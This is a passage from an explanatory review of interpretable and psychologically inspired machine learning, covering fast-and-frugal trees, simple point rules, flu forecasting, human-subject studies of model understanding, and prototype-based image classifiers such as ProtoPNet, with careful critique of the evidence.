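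Jung and colleagues estimated that judges who followed the two-feature rule would have released 79% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share who failed to appear would have fallen slightly, from 13.3% to 13.0%. Models with all 64 available features did hardly any better. Nobody knows whether defendants for whom judges set bail would have come back to court if they had been released instead, so a second model had to estimate the missing outcomes. That model could be wrong if judges noticed things about defendants that aren't in the files, so Jung and colleagues recalculated the results with an unrecorded trait that doubled the odds of release and could double or halve the odds of failing to appear. The estimates typically changed by about half a percentage point.

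In his account of psychological AI, Gigerenzer justifies this kind of rounding with a finding from memory research that people recall less precise numbers better. He presents the bail rule as a way to predict recidivism, though it predicts missed court dates, not new crimes. A judge would probably find "2 points" easier to remember than "0.75", but Jung and colleagues tested the rule on records, so no judge had to remember it.

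### How accurate are the simple rules?

Simple rules do about as well as ordinary decision trees. Katsikopoulos reports a comparison that he and three colleagues published in 2020, covering 64 classification tasks, each with 95 to 32,561 cases and 3 to 1,418 cues. Tallying and fast-and-frugal trees each came within about half a percentage point of CART, a standard method for growing decision trees. CART did better on easy tasks, where errors were rare, and the simple rules did better on difficult ones. However, CART dates from 1984, and a single decision tree is not a very strong competitor.

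Phillips and colleagues tested fast-and-frugal trees against stronger competitors on ten public datasets, including ones on heart disease, credit applications and votes in Congress. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, each time building the models on one half and testing them on the other. Fast-and-frugal trees had an average balanced accuracy of 0.83, the same as random forests and a regularised regression (one that penalises large weights). CART had 0.80. Support vector machines, which look for the best boundary between two classes, had the highest average, 0.86, but it excludes two datasets on which the software crashed. On the other eight, fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85 and random forests 0.86, so the differences are small. Fast-and-frugal trees used fewer than two cues per case on average.

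Jung and colleagues found a larger gap. They tested their point rules on 21 public datasets and measured how often a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Rules with at most five features did this 87% of the time, compared with 92% for random forests. Regressions using all the features, 20 on average, did about as well as the rules. The rules were right in 86% of cases, the same as those from a program that searches directly for the best whole-number points and was allowed up to six hours per model.

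The most favourable results are in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2018), which used the trees to predict which parts of ten Java programs contained defects. The trees learned from older versions of each program and made predictions about the newest one. One tree first classes a component as sound if it depends on no more than four others, then uses three further questions to classify the rest. With few exceptions, four-question trees beat all four competing methods.

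Chen and colleagues had picked those four methods at random, one from each of four performance groups in an earlier ranking of 32, so only one came from the top group. They also tested the trees on predicting how long developers would take to close a reported issue, using eight projects and seven time limits. The competitors this time included random forests, and the trees did better in 43 of the 56 comparisons.

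The way these studies measure performance probably favours the trees. Chen and colleagues' program used the same measure to choose each tree and to judge it afterwards, while the other methods learned without it. Phillips and colleagues' trees were similarly optimised for balanced accuracy, while the competing methods ran on default settings. This matters most when one outcome is rare, because a method optimised for overall accuracy can do well by nearly always predicting the common outcome. A fairer test would optimise every method for the same measure.

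The results, from 2017 to 2020, are also getting old, and some of the data are older still, such as congressional votes from 1984. Phillips, Jung and Chen and their colleagues all left out gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and which have since become a standard choice for data in tables. The 2026 benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, includes shallow decision trees, but these are not necessarily fast-and-frugal. An ordinary tree three levels deep can contain seven questions and eight endings, while a fast-and-frugal tree of the same depth has three questions and four endings. Results for shallow trees in general therefore don't show how well fast-and-frugal trees would do today.

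### Predicting the flu from last week's figure

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were due to flu. Its engineers started with 50 million search queries and selected 45 variables. The model had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, and it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google then raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut down Flu Trends in 2015.

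*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's flu forecast with the simple rule behind Gigerenzer's, which predicts that the share of doctor visits due to flu will be the same as last week. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the simple rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's forecast by 0.38. Gigerenzer puts these errors at 9% and 20% of the true figure.

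Several details weaken this result as support for psychology. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes each week's count on the following Friday and revises it later. The main comparison used the revised figures, which nobody had at the time. With the first published figures, where these were available, the simple rule's error rises to 13%, while Google's is still 20%. The rule also can't make its forecast until Friday, when the week it predicts has only a day left, while Google updated its estimate daily. Someone who wanted an estimate on Monday would have had to apply the rule to a count from two weeks earlier.

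Katsikopoulos and colleagues also fitted a regression to last week's count. It did as well as the simple rule on the revised figures and slightly better on the first published ones, with an error of 12%. This suggests that the main advantage over Google came from using the latest official count and copying a human habit added little. The rule is still easier to explain than the regression and needs no fitting.

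The rule's advantage also shrinks for forecasts further ahead. Gigerenzer describes a test in which a neural network, a random forest and two regressions all failed to beat the rule one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network did best at three or four weeks. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* proposes a variant that extends the latest trend. If the share of visits for flu rose from 2.0% to 2.4%, it would predict a further rise to 2.8%.

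Businesses use a similar rule to predict which customers will come back. Managers at an airline and a clothing company counted customers as active if they had bought something in the past nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues recount that this rule was wrong for 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model was wrong for 27% and 25%. At an online CD shop, the two did equally well.

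### Why ignoring information can help

Records contain coincidences as well as patterns. Suppose three of the lender's 120 past borrowers were dentists and all three defaulted. A model that considers every occupation might learn to refuse dentists, which would improve its results on the past loans but probably worsen them on new ones. This is called overfitting. A rule with three questions is less prone to it because it can't cover such details. It will fit the past loans less well, so a fair comparison must use cases that none of the models has learned from.

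Ignoring cues also does little harm to accuracy when one cue matters much more than the others. Suppose the best possible formula gives 4 points for a clean payment record, 2 for a modest loan and 1 for a long time in the job. If two applicants differ on the payment record, the other cues can add up to only 3 points, so they can never reverse the decision. Take-the-best therefore always chooses the same applicant as the full formula.

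Rounding does limited damage for a different reason. A decision depends only on whether a score falls above or below the cut-off, so small errors in the score usually change nothing. Jung and colleagues worked this out for the case where the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread. They treat simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores. If A is the chance that the full model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, the simple rule's chance is

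Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ))

Here γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A is 90% and γ is 0.5, the simple rule gets 85%. Across their 21 datasets, γ averaged 0.22, which would lower 90% to about 88%. But the "full model" is a regression, so the formula doesn't account for patterns that random forests find and regressions miss.

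Such patterns are one reason simple rules sometimes do badly. On a dataset of chess endgames, where the effect of one piece's position depends on the others, all of Jung and colleagues' point rules and regressions performed poorly. Trees work less well when many weak cues matter equally. Phillips and colleagues give the example of ten cues with the same weight, where no single cue is much use but their sum predicts the outcome well. A tree with four questions leaves out most of the cues. Tallying would suit this case perfectly, so a designer still has to know which kind of simple rule fits the problem.

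A small difference in accuracy can also mean many more errors. In one of the ten datasets, on whether a room was occupied, fast-and-frugal trees had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 and most other methods 0.99, so the trees made about four times as many errors.

### The checkpoint records

The tree for NATO checkpoints in Afghanistan combined the one cue soldiers relied on with others, such as intelligence that made a car suspicious. Katsikopoulos and his co-author applied the tree to past incidents and estimated that it would have reduced civilian casualties from 204 to 78, but no soldier used it at a checkpoint. If soldiers had used it, drivers and attackers might have behaved differently, and soldiers under threat might not have followed it correctly.

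The records also contain little evidence about a checkpoint's other purpose, stopping attackers. The data include so few suicide attacks that a rule classing every car as civilian would have been right more than 99% of the time. It would have prevented all the civilian casualties but let every attacker through. The fall in civilian casualties alone therefore can't show that the tree was a better rule.

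The totals in Katsikopoulos's 2024 summary also don't add up. It gives 1,160 incidents, made up of 7 suicide attacks and 1,053 incidents with civilians, but those sum to 1,060. The most likely explanation is a mistyped digit, but the summary could also have left out 100 incidents of some other kind. The casualty figures don't depend on the total.

### Do people decide this way?

The soldiers seem to have used a single cue, and the managers who counted nine months since the last purchase used a simple rule. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reported in 2003 that a short rule that considers one cue at a time described bail decisions in two London courts better than a rule that weighs all the cues. Laboratory results are more mixed. In experiments by Ben Newell, David Shanks and colleagues in the early 2000s, participants paid for information about companies before choosing which to invest in.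 Some behaved as if they were using take-the-best, but many kept buying information after finding a cue that favoured one company. Other experiments found that people are more likely to use take-the-best when information is expensive.

It is hard to tell from decisions alone how someone made them, because different procedures often lead to the same choice. If a judge sets bail for every defendant who has missed court twice, a one-question tree will predict those decisions even if the judge considered ten other facts each time. Phillips and colleagues do not claim that the trees in their package describe how anyone decides. They warn that their program may pick cues that the decision maker never noticed, or put them in an order that makes no psychological sense. They suggest looking for other evidence, such as whether people take longer over cases that a tree settles at a later question.

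The judges in Jung and colleagues' data did not use the two-feature rule. They released young defendants with two or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one, though the younger group was much more likely to miss court again. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, and others released only half. A model that copied these judges would have been more human-like than the points table, but it would have repeated their inconsistencies.

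## Whether people can follow short rules and notice their errors

A rule can predict well on past records and still be hard for a person to use. *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree* (Chng, 2017) tested whether people find fast-and-frugal trees easier to use than trees built by C4.5, a standard algorithm that puts no limit on how a tree branches. Participants learned one of the two types of tree, then evaluated cars by applying its rules from memory. The preliminary results suggested that the fast-and-frugal tree was easier to use, even when both trees had the same number of cues.

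This is weak evidence, because the experiment appeared only as a one-paragraph conference abstract that left out the number of participants and their scores, and no full report seems to have followed. The C4.5 tree may also have been longer, since an ordinary tree can test the same cue on several branches, so participants who were given it may simply have had more to memorise.

Chng also found that the participants who succeeded with the C4.5 tree had pruned it in their heads to something like a fast-and-frugal tree. Perhaps people find that form natural, but limited memory could also explain the result. People who can't remember a whole tree will drop branches, and cutting enough branches off almost any tree leaves a chain of questions.

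### Remembering a rule and reading it

In a much larger study, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. To explain the network, they gave people a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or both. People sometimes had the explanation in front of them and sometimes had to remember it.

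The tree helped most with mushrooms, and the weights helped most with wine, where the effects of the attributes were roughly additive. But people made worse predictions when they had to remember the tree than when they could see it, while having to remember the weights did not make their predictions worse. So if-then rules are not always the easiest to use from memory.

These were ordinary trees, and interviews with 24 students suggest why they were hard to remember. One student recalled a path that tested a wine's alcohol twice, first against a threshold of 11 and later against 9.8. Another compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. A fast-and-frugal tree normally asks about each cue once, so nobody can confuse two thresholds for the same cue. This difference could explain Chng's result without any assumption about how people naturally decide.

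Students who had seen the weights often ignored the exact numbers. They remembered whether each attribute counted for or against an answer, looked at whether its value was high or low, and judged which answer the attributes favoured overall. This strategy resembles tallying, except that students let some attributes count for more than others. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of the students' strategies, and their analysis suggests that this one worked better than approximate arithmetic when the numbers were large.

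In both experiments, some people simplified the model. This is a sensible way to cope, but the simplified version may give different answers from the original. If loan officers are going to drop half the branches anyway, the lender might do better to adopt a shorter tree, because it can test that tree's accuracy.

People were also worse at finding a change that would alter the network's answer than at predicting the answer, which fits what Slack and colleagues found with their "what if" questions. Participants may have made some errors in either task because the tree and the weights only approximated the network.

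### When the shorter model is harder

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) found in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that people sometimes understand a larger model better. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning five questions about each of two explanations of a random forest that predicted diabetes. One was a decision tree with 31 nodes, counting both questions and endings. The other was a much shorter rule list, a series of if-then lines in which each applies only if none of the earlier ones did.

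The students answered significantly more questions correctly about the tree than about the list (p = 0.02). To answer one question about the list, they had to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

This counts against the claim about fast-and-frugal trees because such a tree is a kind of rule list, with one cue per line. Our loan applicant made a similar mistake when she overlooked the third question. The results may differ because of the setting. Chng's participants worked from memory, where a short chain helps, while the students had the model in front of them and could trace a path through it.

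Format may also have mattered, because the tree was a diagram and the list looked like a computer program, and Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions to each. In a second test, on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the students did about as well with a 15-node tree as with a smaller set of separate rules. The study is a good reason not to assume that the model with fewer lines is easier to follow, though it doesn't show that trees are better than lists in general.

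Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, offer an explanation of how a large tree can be easy to follow. They had 69 people answer 98 questions about trees with different numbers of endings and branches. How far down the tree a person had to look for the answer mattered most. A perfectly balanced tree with 31 nodes contains 15 questions, but classifying a single patient requires answering only four of them.

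### Ratings, speed and correct answers

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three programs for the same pole-balancing task: a tree, a list and a neural network. Participants predicted what each program would do in five situations, then rated how easy it was to understand and use. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them.

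Silva and colleagues report the ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct, and people can be quick and satisfied but still wrong. They had also simplified the network so that people could do the sums by hand. This probably made the network do better in the comparison, since participants who saw the full version afterwards said they would have given up on it. The study is therefore decent evidence that people prefer trees and lists to networks, but weak evidence that they understand trees and lists better.

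*ReShap* (2026) describes a study that does count correct answers. Fifty people predict the moves of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, and the researchers also record their response times and trust. But everyone works with the same tree, which the researchers chose partly because its rules looked the clearest. A high score would show that people can follow this tree, but they might have followed another model just as well.

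Correct predictions don't show that a person knows the rule, because a wrong rule can give the right answer most of the time. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 of the participants who received fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of an AI system's decisions. Only 12 of them could state its rule, while nine stated a wrong rule and two said they had found no pattern. People can also misapply a rule they know. Among participants whose explanations were only 85% correct, 17 stated the rule correctly, but nine of those predicted less than 80% of the decisions.

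### Predicting a model, following it and correcting it

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are the best evidence on what people do with a model once they can predict its output. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first two, the model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the versions of the model gave the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model looked. Another group had no model.

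| Experiment | People | Predicting the model's price | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Correcting its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two features and visible weights | No significant difference | Worse with visible weights |
| Prices scaled down to US levels | 750 | Best with two features and visible weights | No significant difference | Worse with visible weights |
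| People estimate prices before they see the model | 1,000 | Not asked | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Some people get a warning about odd layouts | 800 | Not asked | Not reported | Worse with visible weights, but no significant difference with the warning |

For following, the table compares the two-feature model with visible weights to the eight-feature model with hidden ones. In the first two experiments, the researchers measured how far a person's final estimate was from the model's price. The third also used a standard measure called weight of advice:

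|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees the model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million, the weight given to the model's price is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the model's price. People gave the simple, visible model about as much weight as the complex, hidden one. They also gave the hidden model's prices about the same weight when those prices were labelled as a human expert's.

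On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's estimates. In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the simple, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't act on this confidence, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

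Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its price only when there were few of them. People who saw all eight weights predicted worst of the four groups with a model, worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. If a lender has a long formula, publishing all of it could be worse than publishing nothing, at least for readers with only a minute or two.

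The errors on the odd apartment came from a weight that people could see. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered whether people who were good at predicting the model's price had anchored on it, since they had already worked out the inflated figure when they gave their own estimate. But in the fourth experiment nobody had to predict the model's price, and among people who got no warning, those who could see the weights still did worse. So anchoring on their own prediction can't be the whole explanation, and information overload fits better.

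In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned there would be a model, and seeing the model's weights then did no harm. They may have noticed the strange layout while thinking about the apartment itself, or stuck to their first estimate. Either way, asking a loan officer for a judgment before showing the model's answer seems like an easy precaution.

The visible weights did help the researchers, who noticed that the model put a very high value on bathrooms, so they invented an apartment that would expose the problem. Weights can therefore be useful to someone who is looking for errors and has time to think, even if they distract a person working through one case after another. The experiments used a single linear model and members of the public. A fast-and-frugal tree shows fewer numbers and might distract people less, but these experiments didn't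 include one.

### Finding an error takes knowledge of the subject

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a more general reason why people can predict a model and still miss its mistakes. An explanation can teach people about the model's answers, but nobody can tell where those answers are wrong without some knowledge of the correct ones. They argue that an explanation can help people find errors only in combination with what they already know about the subject. The loan applicant, for example, needed to know about her employer to spot the error in her file.

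In one set of experiments, people were more likely to agree with a model's answer when researchers removed the cues that let them use their own intuitions. They were also more likely to agree when the explanation matched those intuitions. If a human-like model gives the reasons people expect, they may accept its answer more readily, even when it is wrong.

Bastani and colleagues describe a case in which an expert found a problem. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, their tree predicted a lower risk of diabetes for those who had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who looked at the tree knew of no medical link, but suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The records were consistent with this explanation: similar patients with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with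 one. A hospital that relied on the prediction might stop helping patients whose risk was low because of that help. The tree made the pattern visible, but the physician needed medical knowledge to recognise the problem. This single case doesn't show how often experts would find such errors.

### Comparing trees of the same length

None of these experiments isolates the effect of human-likeness. Chng's fast-and-frugal tree was probably shorter than the model it was compared with, and Silva and colleagues compared trees and lists with a network that required arithmetic. The apartment experiments varied the number of features and whether the weights were visible, but neither change made the model more like a person.

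*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) comes closer to testing this. Participants get advice from a decision aid whose mistakes may or may not resemble human ones, and the experimenters vary its stated accuracy separately. But participants aren't given a rule to follow, so the design can show whether people rely more on a machine that makes mistakes like theirs, but not whether they understand how it decides.

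To test fast-and-frugal trees fairly, an experimenter could compare two loan rules that have the same three questions and four endings each. The fast-and-frugal version would be the lender's original tree. The other would first ask about missed payments, then ask applicants who had missed one about their job and everyone else about the size of the loan.

The branching tree always settles a case in two questions. The fast-and-frugal tree takes one, two or three, so the experimenter would choose equal numbers of cases that end at the first, second and third question. Its average is then (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, the same as the branching tree's. Both trees should also refuse the same share of the test cases, because otherwise people could do better with one of them just by guessing "refuse".

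Half the participants would work from memory and half with the tree in front of them. Everyone would predict decisions, say what change would reverse them, and look for obvious mistakes in a few applicants' files. If the fast-and-frugal tree did better only from memory, that would reconcile Chng's result with Bastani and colleagues'. If the two trees did equally well throughout, the advantage Chng reported probably came from length.

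Even if people clearly did better with the fast-and-frugal tree, the reason would be uncertain. They might find it easier because they decide that way themselves, or because a single chain of questions is easier to memorise than a set that branches. The experimenter could separate these explanations by checking whether the tree is most helpful to people who use one cue at a time when they decide without a model.

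## Classifying by resemblance to typical examples

A lender could also judge an applicant by the past borrowers she most resembles, without using questions or points. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people classify by resemblance, and both reject the older assumption that every concept has an exact definition. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognition-Inspired Hierarchical Fuzzy Learning Machine*, recount how Wittgenstein challenged that assumption in 1953 by questioning whether anyone could define the concept of a game.

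In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. According to prototype theory, people compare a new animal with an idealised typical bird. According to exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978, they compare it with many birds they remember. Robert Nosofsky later gave exemplar theory a mathematical form. In his model, the similarity between two cases falls exponentially with the distance between them, and people tend to choose the category whose remembered members have the highest total similarity to the new case.

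The two accounts can disagree. Suppose three past borrowers repaid loans of 30%, 40% and 50% of their annual income, and three others defaulted on loans of 58%, 62% and 150%. Our applicant wants to borrow 60%. The average loan was 40% among those who repaid and 90% among those who defaulted, so she is closer to the typical borrower who repaid. But two of the defaulters borrowed almost the same share of their income, and a loan officer who remembers them would refuse her.

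If exemplar theory is right, a model that classifies as people do might need to store hundreds of cases. People compare new cases with remembered ones effortlessly, but they could hardly read through every case stored in the model.

### Storing the most typical cases

Angelov and Gu present the Deep Rule-Based classifier as a first step towards anthropomorphic machine learning. It is a compromise between the two accounts because it stores real examples, but only typical ones, and can store several for each class.

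The program first cleans up an image, for instance by scaling or rotating it, and a "feature descriptor" then turns the image into a list of numbers. If the program were sorting loans instead, each borrower who repaid could be a dot on a chart, placed by the size of the loan and the time in the job. The dots would crowd together in some places, and the borrower where each crowd is densest would become a prototype. The program processes each case once and then discards it, keeping only the prototypes and some running totals. For example, if four borrowers had an average loan of 50% of income and a fifth borrows 60%, the program can work out the new average, (4 × 50 + 60) / 5 = 52%, without the first four files.

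For a new case x, each class gets the score of its nearest prototype p:

score = exp(−‖x − p‖²)

Here ‖x − p‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers. The score is 1 if the case and the prototype are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The model assigns the case to the class with the highest score. One version of Nosofsky's formula has the same form, but it adds up the similarities to all the remembered members instead of using only the nearest.

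Suppose the lender has three prototypes. Our applicant wants to borrow 0.6 times her annual income and, according to her file, has held her job for eight months, or about 0.7 years.

| Prototype | Loan ÷ income | Years in job | Squared distance from applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, A | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.09 + 1.69 = 1.78 | 0.17 |
| Repaid, B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 0.77 |
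| Defaulted | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.92 |

The score is 0.77 for repaying and 0.92 for defaulting, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender can show her the defaulter she resembles, and she can see that both had been in their jobs for only a short time.

If the lender corrects her file to six years in the job, her highest score is about 0.0000001, for prototype A. She would get the loan because the other scores are even lower, but none of the three prototypes is much like her. Angelov and Gu propose using such low scores to recognise unfamiliar cases.

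The calculation also has the weakness that its scores depend on the units used. If the lender recorded time in the job in decades instead of years, differences in time would count for very little. With the original file, the score for prototype B would then be 0.99 and the defaulter's 0.96, so she would get the loan. Designers normally put all the facts on a common scale, but someone has to choose it, and a reader who sees only the stored borrowers can't tell how much each fact counts.

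### The mislabelled house

Angelov and Gu illustrate how a person could correct such a system. They start with one photograph of a typical house from each of the UK, Greece and Japan. As the program processes more photographs, it adds prototypes for each country. One of the prototypes in the Japanese group is a typical Chinese house with the wrong label. The user takes it out of the Japanese rule and makes it the first prototype of a new rule for China. Each class has its own rule, so the other rules don't change and nobody has to retrain the system.

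This is an advantage over an ordinary neural network, where the effect of a wrong label is spread over many weights and nobody can simply delete it. But the example is only an illustration, as Angelov and Gu report no test of whether users would find the wrong house. Finding it requires knowing what Chinese and Japanese houses look like, and is easier here because there are only a few photographs to check.

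They suggest the same approach for medicine. A doctor would choose a few typical ill and healthy patients, which is less work than specifying hundreds or thousands of mathematical functions for measurements such as blood pressure and temperature. This seems to make the system easier to build, but it doesn't show whether another doctor could understand its decisions.

### Comparing parts of an image

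Photographs of the same bird species can differ in pose, light and background, so comparing whole photographs doesn't work very well. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with parts of its training images. They wanted its reasoning to agree with "the way humans describe their own thinking in classification tasks". This is a more careful aim than copying how people recognise birds, because people may not have access to the process they describe.

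ProtoPNet first uses an ordinary image network to turn a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each described by between 128 and 512 numbers. It measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Each prototype keeps only the score of its best patch. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for the typical head of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. For each species, the network then adds up the scores, multiplied by weights, and the highest total decides the answer.

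The prototypes start as lists of numbers that correspond to no picture. The training procedure rewards the network if each photograph has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and no patch close to those of other species. It then replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a real photograph of the right species, so that people can look at it. A last step pushes the weights between each prototype and the other species towards zero, because Chen and colleagues didn't want the network to classify a bird as one species because it isn't another.

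On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same network without prototypes, depending on the underlying image network. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy, close to some of the best networks of the time. However, each ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, so the combined model has about 6,000 prototypes.

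### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each step whether a certain prototype is present in the image. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heat maps of the important regions. GradCAM explains an ordinary network afterwards, while BagNet adds up evidence from small regions. The 19 online studies had 950 participants. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people had to rely on the explanations.

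In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one. Guessing in this second task would have been right 25% of the time.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed incorrect predictions | Chose correctly out of four, when the model was right |
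|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The average of how often they accepted right predictions and how often they rejected wrong ones was 60% with ProtoPNet, 59% with BagNet, 53% with GradCAM and 52% with ProtoTree, compared with 50% for guessing. ProtoPNet therefore did no worse than the heat maps, but it didn't help much.

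GradCAM's better result in the choice between four predictions is misleading. When its underlying network was wrong, people found the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. So they could often identify the network's answer but not tell whether it was correct. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on this task only with photographs that the model had classified correctly, so the last column can't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the model is wrong.

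Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving. They also rated their understanding lower after they saw their results, as the private lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study did.

More recent studies have found much the same problem. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to an already trained network, people confirmed correct predictions more often than chance but struggled to identify incorrect ones. *ProDG* (2026) gave people an easier task. They saw two explanations of an image, one from the classes that the network had activated most strongly and one from random classes, and chose the better match. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, a large collection of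 everyday photographs. But this is a weak test of understanding, because a photograph of a dog will rarely resemble parts of a piano.

One result from outside image recognition is more encouraging. In Hase and Bansal's study, the prototype method helped students predict how a change to a case would affect the model's output. Perhaps people find it easier to see what two film reviews have in common than what two patches of feathers do.

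### Do the matched parts look alike?

The explanation "this looks like that" works only if the two parts look alike to the person reading it. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of the matched parts and compared the ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree there was almost no correlation (0.06). The same participants understood how a decision tree works, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly, but they had trouble with the individual steps because they couldn't tell when the model would count a prototype as present.

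The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the two tasks. Agreement between people and the model would have produced a negative correlation, but neither result was statistically significant. The p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten data points, probably the ten prototypes of each species in order, and with so few, even a fairly strong relationship could easily miss significance. The study therefore gives good evidence of a gap for ProtoTree but not for ProtoPNet.

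*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these studies for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine-grained scales, which tends to be unreliable. It also objects that participants saw the prototypes sorted by species and without their scores, so they couldn't follow the model's process. The criticism of the ratings is fair, but if participants had seen the scores, they could have found the model's answer by picking the largest total, without looking at the birds.

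In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested how ProtoPNet measures similarity. They took bird photographs that the network classified correctly and chose a prototype that it had matched to a sensible place, such as a head matched to a head. Then they tried to move the match elsewhere by changing the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. The network now matched the prototypical head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, but still named the right species.

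Someone has to design such noise on purpose, so most users will never encounter it. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The trained network gave compressed test photographs of these species high similarity scores, and the explanations looked sensible. With uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the scores dropped sharply and the network's accuracy fell. It had been relying partly on the compression, though the explanation showed only parts of birds.

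The same could happen in a hospital. If most tumour images came from one scanner, a network could match a new image to a stored tumour because both contain that scanner's noise. The radiologist would see two similar patches of tissue and might well agree with the match. A prototype shows where the network found a similarity, but not whether the similarity is in the shape, the colour or something invisible.

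This is less of a problem with a loan file. Our applicant's squared distance from the defaulter was 0.04 for loan size plus 0.04 for time in the job, and the lender could print both numbers. Nobody can break down the distance between two patches of feathers this way, because the hundreds of numbers used to compute it have no names.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't reject prototypes. They found that training on altered images made the network harder to mislead but less accurate. Other researchers address the gap more directly by training networks on people's judgments of similarity.

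### Thousands of prototypes

Kim and colleagues showed participants simplified versions of both models, because ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and ProtoTree's 511 questions were too much for them. For ProtoPNet, the team left out most of the technical details and showed only the matches. For ProtoTree, they followed the model's decisions up to the last two questions and let participants answer those. The full models would presumably have been harder to use.

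A large collection of prototypes can be easy to use if each decision depends on only a few of them, just as Piltaver and colleagues found that people can follow a large tree if the path is short. In the Deep Rule-Based classifier, only the nearest prototype of each class matters. A lender with 2,000 stored borrowers could show our applicant the most similar one who repaid and the most similar one who defaulted, and she could check which is closer. She would find it much harder to work out what would reverse the decision, because any change might bring her close to a borrower she hasn't seen. ProtoPNet is harder to check because it adds up ten scores for each species and compares 200 totals. The ten matches for the winning species don't show why a similar species lost.

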